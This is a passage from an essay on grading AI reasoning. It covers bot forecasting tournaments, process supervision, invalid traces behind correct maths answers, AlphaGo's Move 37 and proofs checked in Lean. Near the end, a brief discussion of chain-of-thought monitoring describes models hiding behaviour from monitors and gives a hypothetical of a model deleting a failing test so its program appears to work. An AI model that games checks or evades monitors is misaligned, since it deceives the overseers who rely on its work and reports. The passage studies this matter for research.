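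The conditions help explain the superforecasters' accuracy. World politics rarely gives clear feedback, but a forecasting tournament provides it by asking more than a hundred precise questions a year. The conditions also apply to a model that gives a verdict without usable reasons, like the doctor who recognises an embolism at a glance. If developers trained the model on a great many questions with known outcomes, it has had more practice than any person could get. If they trained it on which answers people preferred, it had a chance to learn what people like to read rather than what predicts outcomes. The same model can meet the conditions for short-term economic forecasts but not for marriage advice, and write equally fluently about both.

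A fire commander's employer can look up how many fires she has attended, but users of a model seldom know what feedback shaped its judgement on a given subject, so they can't easily check Kahneman and Klein's second condition. Testing the model's forecasts directly is usually more practical.

### AI forecasters against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run such tests since 2024. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, usually by taking each team's median forecast. In the scores below, zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative number means the professionals did better. A score of −20 on a yes-or-no question means the bots assigned the actual outcome about four fifths of the probability that the professionals did.

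| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Wilson (2026) published these figures in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on 1 December. The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

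Results from other contests are similar. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August a bot was ahead of two people in the summer Metaculus Cup, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached the same conclusion from the institute's own benchmark. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 entrants scored worse than the price they saw and that none demonstrably beat it, so a bot that copied the price would have outscored most of them. A good record on those questions may therefore reflect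 other people's judgement, and any rationale such a bot gave would have little to do with its accuracy.

### Do models' rationales predict their accuracy?

The features Karvetski and colleagues identified are unlikely to indicate accuracy in models as they did in people, because a developer can ask a model to include them. In spring 2026, for example, Metaculus gave 65 of its own bots the same prompt, which required them to write down how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one scenario for each answer before answering a yes-or-no question. Metaculus also told the bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo.

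Weak and strong bots would thus both mention the status quo and both sides, yet their scores differed widely. The best of these bots averaged 11.3 points against the others and the twelfth averaged 5.9, with 53 more below it. The differences must come mostly from something other than whether a bot included these parts, such as how well it judged which scenario was more likely.

A fairer test would have one model forecast the same question many times, as Feng and colleagues did with mathematics, and check whether the attempts that used better comparison classes came closer to the outcome. Material for such studies is becoming available. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes the reasoning and probabilities of three AI forecasting companies and tracks which questions have resolved.

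### Where a record can replace an argument

Few people ask a weather service to justify its forecast for tomorrow, because it has made thousands of similar forecasts that anyone could check within a day. A model's record can likewise replace a justification for questions that resolve soon and clearly, provided that the next question resembles the earlier ones and the model didn't just copy a better source.

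Developers replace models every few months, and a new version has no forecasting record of its own. Testing it on old questions works only if its training data didn't include the answers. A record also describes average performance, so it gives little assurance about rare events such as wars, where even a good forecaster has few cases to learn from.

Many important questions have no outcome that could settle them, such as whether a daughter should report her father to the licensing authority or whether promises to the dead are binding. Outcomes often settle policy questions only in part. A city that refuses to subsidise a stadium learns what happens without the subsidy but not what would have happened with it. In such cases people have to judge the argument, despite the problems with doing so.

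Even when a record exists, a decision-maker may need more than a probability. Directive 203 asks for indicators because someone told that an attack has a 20 per cent chance also wants to know what would raise it to 60. In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle (2025) describes three tests that agencies have used: whether a report met the standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. He considers none of them perfect. The experiment by Tetlock's team suggests that agencies can combine at least the first two. Individual forecasters in the hybrid group were about as accurate as those held accountable only for outcomes, and their rationales persuaded readers almost as often as the process group's.

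## Correct answers with invalid steps in school mathematics

School mathematics problems, unlike moral dilemmas, have answer keys, so a program can grade the answers immediately. Researchers can also check the steps by hand or, for specially built problems, with another program. They can therefore measure how often a model reaches the right answer through reasoning that doesn't support it.

### Marking answers or marking steps

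*Outcome supervision* gives a model feedback only on its final answer, while *process supervision* gives it feedback on each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on GSM8K, the school word problems that Kim and Yang later used for training. Both methods produced similar shares of wrong answers. Human raters also checked the steps in 200 correctly answered problems per model. They found at least one mistake in 12.4 per cent of the solutions from the best outcome-supervised model, compared with 3.8 per cent for the best process-supervised model.

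These figures are uncertain because the raters often disagreed. If a mistake counts only when both raters saw it, the first figure falls to 2.1 per cent, and if one rater is enough, it rises to 22.8 per cent. Under the same two rules, the second ranges from 0.5 to 7.1 per cent. Uesato and colleagues also found a way to get better steps without anyone marking them. They trained a separate model to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer, then rewarded the solver according to these predictions instead of the answer itself. This gave an error rate of 5.5 per cent.

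Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) that process supervision had a clearer advantage on harder problems. They paid people to label each step of a model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels. In one problem, a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. If x is the numerator, the step "5x = 6x − 14" is correct and useful, so it should be labeled positive. A step that is technically valid but a poor idea should be labeled neutral.

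They trained a *process reward model* on these labels to estimate the probability that each step is correct. Multiplying the probabilities gives a score for the whole solution, so a solution with ten steps at 95 per cent each scores 0.60. They then had the model choose the best of 100 attempts at each question from recent American exams and contests. Its choice was correct 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for a grader trained on final answers and 61.3 per cent for a majority vote. Part of the reason is that a grader trained on final answers learns to give high scores to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps. Lightman and colleagues tested the graders only on choosing between solutions and did not use them to train the solver.

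### Graders that pass too much

Process supervision has since become less popular. In 2025, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards for the answer and the output format, but not for the steps. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) write in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that process reward models "have taken a back seat" since then. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model in training can exploit a learned grader's mistakes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing learned graders with checks run by a program.

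Proofs have no final answer to compare with a key, so someone has to check their steps. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had experts label 1,860 steps in models' solutions to recent olympiad problems. A leading process reward model had scored 78.3 out of 100 at finding the first mistake on an older, easier benchmark. On *Hard2Verify* it scored 37.3, while GPT-5 scored 69.7. The weaker graders failed because they marked nearly every step correct.

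*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same fault in newer models marking university-level proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96 per cent of the valid proofs but rejected only 38 per cent of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 was more balanced, accepting 79 per cent of the valid proofs and rejecting 73 per cent of the invalid ones. The researchers deliberately kept proofs on which an automated grader gave inconsistent verdicts, so ordinary proofs should be easier to mark. Developers have also released stronger models since. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a model reading whole proofs caught eight of ten invalid ones. Those it missed presented unfamiliar false claims in a form that looked rigorous.

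Graders also differ on what to do after a mistake. Pandit and colleagues mark every later step that depends on it as wrong. Kong and colleagues separate fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation, because the first error in a proof often isn't the one that ruins it. The second method better shows whether the argument works.

### Four criteria for a step

In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) sorted the many standards that researchers apply to steps into four groups. The table illustrates the groups with the £80 jacket, which costs £55 after a 25 per cent discount and a £5 voucher.

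| Criterion | A step fails if | Example of failure | Closest idea in informal logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | It misstates the question or the evidence supplied | "The jacket costs £100" | Acceptability |
| Validity | It doesn't follow from earlier steps, or contains a miscalculation | "25 per cent of £80 is £15" | Sufficiency |
| Coherence | It relies on something that no earlier step supplied | "Subtract £5 from £60", with no word of where the £60 came from | Unstated premises |
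| Utility | It doesn't help to reach the correct answer | "The total saving is about 31 per cent" | Relevance |

The matches are loose. Groundedness takes the supplied material as given, so if a document wrongly states that Einstein died in 1965, a step that repeats the date counts as grounded. Govier would ask whether the document is reliable. That difference would matter for a medical question, but it doesn't for a word problem about a jacket.

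Researchers also differ in how strictly they define validity. Some require a step to follow from earlier ones, while others require only that it doesn't contradict them. The argument that went from a rain forecast to Bermuda to the butler's guilt would pass the weaker test.

Utility differs most from its counterpart, relevance, because it depends on the answer key, whereas a reader can judge whether a premise is relevant without knowing the answer. Researchers often estimate utility by having a model continue from a step many times and counting how often it reaches the correct answer. A false step from which the model usually recovers would then score well. Lee and Hockenmaier found that graders trained on such estimates were worse at judging validity than graders trained on correctness labels. Yet right answers to hard problems often come with wrong steps. In ProcessBench, a benchmark they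 cite, 51.8 per cent of correct answers to olympiad-level problems had invalid traces.

None of the four criteria covers Johnson's demand that an arguer deal with objections. Lee and Hockenmaier also warn that current methods handle long traces badly. If a model points out its own mistake, the correction contradicts an earlier step and doesn't contribute directly to the answer, so it can lose marks for both validity and utility. TRACE also penalised self-checks, but for different reasons.

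### The manatee problem

All these graders, human or machine, make mistakes. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using iGSM, a program by Tian Ye and colleagues that generates school-style word problems and records exactly which quantities each answer depends on. Here is one of its problems, reworded more plainly.

Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs are there in a salt marsh?

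The arithmetic is modulo 23, so numbers return to 0 after 22, much as a clock starts again after 12. For example, 21 + 18 is 39, which becomes 16. The correct trace has five steps and leaves out the walruses.

1. Ilea per manatee: 18
2. Manatees per marsh: 3 + 18 = 21
3. Salivary glands per manatee: 21
4. Organs per manatee: 21 glands + 18 ilea = 16
5. Organs per marsh: 21 manatees × 16 organs = 14

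A program then makes four checks on a model's trace, and the trace is valid only if it passes all of them.

| Check | A mistake that fails it |
|---|---|
| Every quantity used already has a definition | Adding the glands in before working out how many there are |
| Each step uses exactly the quantities on record | Working out organs per manatee by adding *manatees per marsh* to the ilea |
| The arithmetic is right | 21 × 16 = 15 |
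| The last step defines the quantity in the question | Stopping at 16 organs per manatee |

The second check involves 21 manatees per marsh and 21 glands per manatee, so a model that adds the wrong 21 still gets 16 organs and the right answer. A reader who only redid the sums would not notice the error.

This example also shows that the check can be too strict. The problem states that the two numbers are equal, so a mathematician could properly replace one with the other. In another problem from the paper, the model needed the number of organs in each owl but used the number of cells. Both happened to be 0, but nothing in the trace justified the swap. The program marks both steps wrong because it compares the quantities with its record and ignores their values.

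### Right answers, wrong steps

Puduppully and colleagues trained small models from scratch on problems that needed up to 15 operations, using only correct traces with no unnecessary steps. They then tested the models on problems that needed up to 23 operations. For comparison, the manatee problem needs five. The last column below is calculated from their published counts and leaves out two kinds of failure, explained under the table.

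| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | The same, on a lenient count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 2.1% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 6.9% |

On the hardest problems, 750 of the 2,376 correct answers came with an invalid trace. Of these traces, 51.2 per cent passed every check on syntax and arithmetic, and failed only when the program compared them with the problem. None of the 750 failed for an arithmetic error, so redoing the arithmetic, a mechanical check that Nwadike and colleagues recommend, would not have caught any of them.

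The lenient count excludes 234 of the 750 because the faulty step used a different quantity with the same value or otherwise came to the right result. Some of these swaps may be as defensible as the one in the manatee problem, but the published counts don't separate defensible swaps from lucky ones. The lenient count also excludes 352 traces that the program couldn't parse. In one of these, the model wrote a capital U where it had defined only a small u, which a teacher might forgive. Excluding both groups entirely is too generous, since many of these must be real mistakes, but the share of invalid traces still rises steeply as the problems get harder.

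We can't infer much from either column about how often this happens in ordinary mathematics. With only 23 possible values, two quantities are often equal by chance. Zeros are also common, and in another 119 of the 750 traces the model later multiplied its mistake by zero. Chance equalities and zeros are both less common in ordinary arithmetic.

The program also passes some bad reasoning. It checks which quantities a step uses but not how the step combines them, so a step that multiplies the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard can pass if both quantities belong in it. At 20 operations, 132 traces passed every check and still reached a wrong answer, nearly all for this reason.

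### Training on the wrong traces

Puduppully and colleagues next trained models on deliberately bad traces. For one model, they paired each problem with the trace of an unrelated problem. In one test problem, each bass had 11 bones of one kind, each shark had the same number of another kind, and the question was how many bones a shark has. The model wrote a trace about canned peas and chicken wings that ended at 0, then gave the correct answer, 11.

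For other models, they shuffled the words and symbols in only the first part of each trace. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
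| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

A model that wrote no trace (last row) scored higher than the 82 per cent for unrelated traces, so those traces didn't help. Many of the familiar problems were short enough for a model to answer directly. On long problems, the model with unrelated traces did little better than always answering 0, which is right about 15 per cent of the time.

Light shuffling barely reduced accuracy, although none of the resulting traces passed the checks. Shuffling "10 per cent" garbled 21 per cent of the text, because the researchers shuffled whole sentences. The program fails a trace for a single fault, but most of each trace was still in order. Even the model with 30 per cent shuffling was far more accurate at 20 operations than the model without traces. A model can evidently still do much of the computation in a partly garbled trace, so an invalid trace doesn't show that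 the model did nothing useful while writing it.

Ye and colleagues argued that models trained on iGSM plan ahead, because their traces leave out irrelevant quantities. Puduppully and colleagues object that the training traces left these out too. When they trained a model on traces that computed everything, only 40 per cent of the traces it produced on problems with 15 operations were free of unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9 per cent for the original model. They also changed the question in a problem while keeping the rest of the text. When asked only about the salivary glands, the original model tended to go on and compute the organs as well. Still, at least 90 per cent of its correct answers to changed questions had no unnecessary steps. Together, these results weaken the case for planning but don't refute it.

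### Mazes

The swapped traces came from an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained models to find a path through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, using logs of A*, a standard search algorithm, as the training traces. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and at each step picks the one with the lowest sum of the distance already travelled and the estimated distance left. A program can replay such a log and reject it if, for example, the search enters a wall or explores a cell that was never on the list.

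On mazes like those in training, one model found a path 79.9 per cent of the time, and 97.7 per cent of its correct paths had a valid trace. In a separate test of a model trained on shorter traces, only 51.8 per cent of the correct paths through the hardest mazes had a valid trace. This resembles the decline in iGSM.

Swapped traces gave a different result on mazes. A model trained without traces found a path 10.0 per cent of the time, while one trained on traces from other mazes found a path 83.3 per cent of the time, slightly better than with correct traces. On a second kind of maze, with open caves and loops, the success rate was 89.1 per cent with swapped traces and 56.2 per cent with correct ones. So writing an A* log helped these models a great deal even when the log described a different maze. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the content of the trace matters more in long word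 problems because they need more calculations that each depend on the last.

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained the models further with reinforcement learning, rewarding them only for correct paths. The accuracy of the model for cave-like mazes rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. The validity of the other model's traces held steady or improved slightly on mazes like those in its training. Rewarding answers can therefore make traces worse as derivations, but it doesn't always.

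### Which sentence mattered?

Even if every step in a trace is valid, a reader may misjudge which steps the model used. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether 80 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, could identify those steps. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 traces on school problems and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Participants saw four earlier sentences and had to pick the one that had influenced the later sentence.

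In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. For the later sentence, which says that each sprint is 60 metres, the correct choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." An obvious choice is the sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres.

Participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They scored 38 per cent on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21 per cent on Qwen3's. Nobody reached 50 per cent, and a background in science or more time on a question made no difference. Even when at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, which happened on 25 questions, that choice was right only 40 per cent of the time.

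The test is harsher than it looks, because the original problem also gives the 60 metres, so deleting the sentence that repeats it takes no information away from the model. Deleting "let me break this down" changed what the model wrote next, but the model might have mentioned the 60 metres a sentence later. So the participants were partly guessing at the model's phrasing. They may have been able to see which sentences supported the answer, which is what Toulmin or Govier would have asked them. But they couldn't tell from reading which sentences the model depended on. Finding that out takes an experiment like the one Nwadike and colleagues propose.

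### Are traces thoughts?

Kambhampati and colleagues conclude from the maze and similar experiments that researchers should stop calling traces "reasoning" or "thinking". They accept that writing a trace improves a model's answers, but deny that users can rely on its apparent meaning. They suggest that the trace may work more like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely. They also cite an experiment by their group in which people who couldn't check an answer were more likely to accept it, whether or not it was correct, when they were shown a trace or a summary of one. They think trust should come from checking the solution.

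Their warning about trust is well supported, but the broader claim relies heavily on results from small models that learned to imitate a fixed format. The iGSM models have 124 million parameters and were trained only on synthetic problems, and Puduppully and colleagues say that their results can't be extended directly to leading models. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing has had far more opportunity to learn to use words in their ordinary sense. The results on the word problems also count against the broader claim. On problems with 20 operations, training on correct traces raised accuracy from 18 to 83 per cent, while training on unrelated traces didn't raise it at all, so the content of the traces mattered.

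Puduppully and colleagues also cite direct evidence from larger models. Melody Guan and colleagues found most leading models fairly but not perfectly monitorable, meaning that a reader of the trace can often detect what the model is doing. Scott Emmons and colleagues found that models struggle to hide their behaviour from a monitor on tasks they can't do without writing out their reasoning.

These findings can hold even if many traces are invalid, because a monitor looks for signs of misconduct, while a marker checks whether the trace justifies the answer. Suppose a model writes that it will delete a failing test so that its program appears to work, then miscounts the remaining tests. The trace is invalid, but it still reveals the plan to a monitor. A marker can't overlook the miscount. The experiments with manatees and mazes are therefore stronger evidence against accepting a trace as an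 argument than against searching it for signs of misconduct.

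## Valid results in unfamiliar form: a Go move and machine-checked proofs

Graders can also reject sound reasoning because it looks wrong. This error is hard to catch because doing so requires a check that doesn't depend on how the reasoning looks. Such checks are sometimes available in Go and mathematics.

### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Players usually make this move, called a shoulder hit, one line lower. Most thought that playing it on the fifth line gave the opponent too much territory along the fourth.

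Commentators at first took the move for a mistake, according to Envisioning's *Move 37*. Part of AlphaGo had learned from records of human games to predict a player's next move, and it estimated the chance of a human choosing this one at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo chose it after searching through possible continuations. Fan Hui, a three-time European champion who was advising DeepMind, didn't understand the move at first either, but after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the 18 black stones already on the board. After losing, Lee said he had never thought AlphaGo's moves unreasonable, Motherboard reported.

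The move would have failed by several standards of expert play. It would almost certainly score zero on a script concordance test with ten panellists, because if each had a one in ten thousand chance of choosing it, the chance that any of them would is about 0.1 per cent.

A coach who marked by convention would have marked earlier moves wrong too. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016) notes that AlphaGo played elsewhere at move 13, when professionals would have extended along the bottom, and at move 15 made a small threat that players usually save for much later. Move 37 made these stones work together, and AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there. A coach who marked each move separately would have missed how they worked together, just as a grader who scores a trace one sentence at a time misses how its premises combine.

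### Why one win is weak evidence

AlphaGo won that game, but it won four of the five games in the match, so it might well have won after an ordinary move too. Suppose it would win 85 per cent of the time after a good move 37 and 80 per cent after a slightly poor one. Someone who first gave the move a 50 per cent chance of being good should then raise that chance only to 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.80), or 51.5 per cent, after the win.

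Lee's most famous move shows the danger. At move 78 of the fourth game, he placed a stone between two of AlphaGo's, and he went on to win. Goethe-Institut's *Machine learning* gives the same estimate for this move, that one human in 10,000 would have tried it. But Uberdude (2018) points out in *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move”*, a Go forum discussion, that the move fails if Black answers correctly. The two moves were estimated to be equally rare and both players won, but only AlphaGo's move has stood up to later analysis.

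That analysis comes from a newer program, KataGo. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have played the same move after one other exchange. This is better evidence than the win because it concerns the move itself, but programs that learn in similar ways can share mistakes. When another forum user had the program Leela Zero continue from Lee's move 78, its first replies matched AlphaGo's in the match. A stronger test would have good programs play many games from the position, half starting with move 37 and half with the best conventional move.

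Professionals also changed their play. In comments that DeepMind (2017) published before a later tournament, the Chinese champion Zhou Ruiyang said that players now felt freer and that no move was impossible any more. A coach grading from a 2015 list of conventions would therefore have marked down some moves that good players made two years later.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

Mathematics has a much stricter check than playing out a game, but mathematicians disagreed about whether to accept that check. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1879 the barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof that mathematicians accepted for over a decade. It was flawed, though it contained key ideas of the eventual proof (Quanta Magazine, 2023).

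In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the infinitely many possible maps to a finite list of cases and had a computer check them all. This took more than 1,000 hours of computer time, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*. *Proofs Versus Experiments* reports that some mathematicians complained about the proof's lack of structure and elegance.

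The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised a more basic objection in 1979. He held that a proof must be convincing, open to formal treatment and *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can check it from beginning to end. Nobody had done that for the computer's part, so anyone who accepted the theorem was relying partly on something like an experiment, in which a program had run on a machine and produced a result. Tymoczko compared this to Martian mathematicians who come to accept results because a genius called Simon says so. He granted that people have better reasons to trust computers than the Martians have to trust Simon, but these reasons come from experience with computers, not from the proof.

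Critics replied that by the same reasoning much of traditional mathematics is experimental too. A long calculation on paper convinces people only if they trust that whoever did it made no mistakes, and mathematicians regularly use theorems whose proofs they haven't read. Kempe's proof supports this reply, because readers could survey all of it and still missed the flaw for over a decade.

The mathematician William Thurston thought in 1994 that the controversy had little to do with doubt and reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". If he was right, surveyability combines two things people want from a proof, assurance that the theorem is true and an understanding of why. A machine can provide the first without the second. Robin Thomas, who helped find a simpler computer proof in the 1990s, still wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result was "not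 yet fully understood".

### What a proof assistant checks

Georges Gonthier then provided stronger assurance by having a *proof assistant* check the whole argument, including the computation, as he describes in *Formal Proof*. To use a proof assistant, someone first writes the definitions and the theorem in a formal language. A person or a model then writes a proof in the same language, usually as commands that the software expands into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic, regardless of the proof's style or length, and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule.

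People still have to check a few things. In Lean, the proof assistant behind most of the 2026 results, an author can temporarily fill a gap with the word "sorry", so a reader must confirm that none remain and that nobody has added an axiom. The kernel could also have a bug, although it is small enough for specialists to examine closely.

Above all, people must check that the formal statement means what they intended. Lean's default whole numbers stop at zero, so Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 unless the author specifies numbers that can be negative. Suppose a shop wants proof that no voucher can push a price below zero, and a programmer represents prices with these whole numbers. Lean will accept a one-line proof, but if the shop's till allows negative prices, the shop might still owe a customer £2 when a £5 voucher is used on a £3 item.

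A formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, together with a bad proof. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who used Lean's result to grade the original argument would have passed a bad proof.

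### Short solutions at the 2025 olympiad

Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, scoring 35 of 42 points, enough to win a student a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so people had to mark them. The olympiad's official coordinators marked Google's proofs by the same criteria as students' and found most of the solutions easy to follow. OpenAI recruited three former medallists, who marked each proof independently and then all had to agree.

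OpenAI's solutions contained sentence fragments and little connecting explanation. They still got full marks, because olympiad markers judge whether a proof is complete and correct, and an expert reader can supply a routine step. Under R-IDEA, the scale for hospital notes, such omissions would have counted as missing explanations. OpenAI chose its own markers, and they knew whose work they were marking. This matters less for a complete proof than for an essay, because anyone who doubts the mark can check the proof for gaps.

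### Proofs that arrived before anyone understood them

By late 2026 AI systems were producing proofs faster than people could read them. In September OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the agents proved that a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that a check in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

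Bastounis and his co-authors compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found places where the two differ. For example, the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function to control one quantity, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and reaches its bound by a different calculation. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative version has to check it separately.

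They also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully into a formal language, but this doesn't prevent anyone from comparing one paper with its code. When they asked a model to look for discrepancies in this passage, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes.

In November the mathematician Terence Tao listed three more AI-assisted results, from most to least "digested" by people, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026). The first was a proof of blow-up for the Euler equations, a related description of fluids, and its three authors had written it up for human readers. The second was a proof of blow-up for Navier–Stokes without any outside force. Its strategy was clear, but it still needed a professional write-up. The third was a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that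 existed only as an enormous Lean file. All three had formal proofs, so a grader who checked only correctness would give them the same mark.

### What rewriting adds

The same month, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) solved another old problem. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable that joins every house in a town. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the best earlier method without random choices took time proportional to n × α(n) for a network of size n. The new algorithm removes the factor α(n), which grows so slowly that it never exceeds 4 for any network anyone could build.

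Khanna and his colleagues write that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. Removing a factor of at most 4 changes little in practice, so much of the algorithm's value lies in what people can learn from it, and they can learn more from a clearer version.

A correct proof may not convey the intuition behind it, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). As a student, he spent many hours on a handwritten manuscript until he felt he had checked every step. When he started to present the details, his adviser asked for the intuition instead, and Fortnow had none. He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it. He adds that early versions of proofs by human authors are often messy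 too.

Rewriting also helps to catch errors in the formal statement that a proof assistant can't detect. Someone who works out why a theorem holds is likely to notice if the statement is trivial or leaves out a condition. AI can do some of this rewriting, and Fortnow finds that Claude writes proofs up better than the OpenAI model that discovered many of them. But somebody still has to decide whether the new version explains anything. Tao (2026) called having one of September's AI-assisted fluid proofs explained to him by telephone "a refreshing change from AI-based communication modalities".

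### Unfamiliar steps, missing steps and unfamiliar concepts

These cases are strange in different ways, and a single paper can be strange in several of those ways. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Lean had checked the proof, but apparently no person yet understood it. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found that the paper used earlier results without explaining how they could apply despite known impossibility results, so steps were missing for her as a reader. The paper also introduced a new way of encoding data, which she called "alien craziness". It was so badly written that she had to ask a model to assemble one claim from pieces scattered through the text.

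| | What the grader sees | Example | Criteria it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar steps | Known parts, used in a way no expert would choose | Move 37 | Agreement with a panel; Walton's question whether other experts agree; fit with a known argumentation scheme |
| Missing steps | Known parts, with gaps between them | OpenAI's olympiad solutions; the terse note about the embolism | R-IDEA's points for explanation; coherence, as Lee and Hockenmaier define it; sufficiency |
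| Unfamiliar concepts | New terms or constructions that carry the argument | The new encoding in the Unique Games proof | LMCA's clarity rating; the Amsterdam rule on usage; acceptability, if the grader can't tell what the premise means |

Bad writing can accompany any of these, but it deserves a separate deduction. A trace that switches between English and Chinese may be ordinary reasoning once translated. In the Unique Games paper, it would be fair to deduct for the scattered claims, since they slow the reader down, but deducting for the new encoding would penalise what may be the paper's main contribution.

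### When no independent check exists

No proof kernel or Go engine can check a moral or political argument, so a grader has to find out more about the unfamiliar part before scoring it. Missing steps are the easiest to deal with, because the grader can ask for them. But a model asked to fill a gap may repair the argument without mentioning it, and the grader then credits the original argument for the repair. The chatbot that turned a bad factorisation into a good Lean proof illustrates this risk. The grader should compare the two versions and flag any claim that changed.

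A grader can test an unfamiliar step by applying it to a case where the answer is already known or where nearly everyone agrees. For example, if a forecasting model infers the chance of a coup from grain prices, the grader can apply that inference to past years. One success would prove little, just as winning one game proved little about move 37.

An unfamiliar concept needs a definition in ordinary words and a test against hard cases. Suppose a model argues for reporting the father with dementia because he has "borrowed independence", meaning freedom that depends on other people bearing a risk they never agreed to. The grader can ask whether learner drivers have borrowed independence too. If they do, the argument also counts against letting them drive, unless the model can explain why society accepts their risk and not the father's. If the concept separates the two cases for a reason people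 recognise, it adds something to the argument, and the grader shouldn't mark it down for being new.

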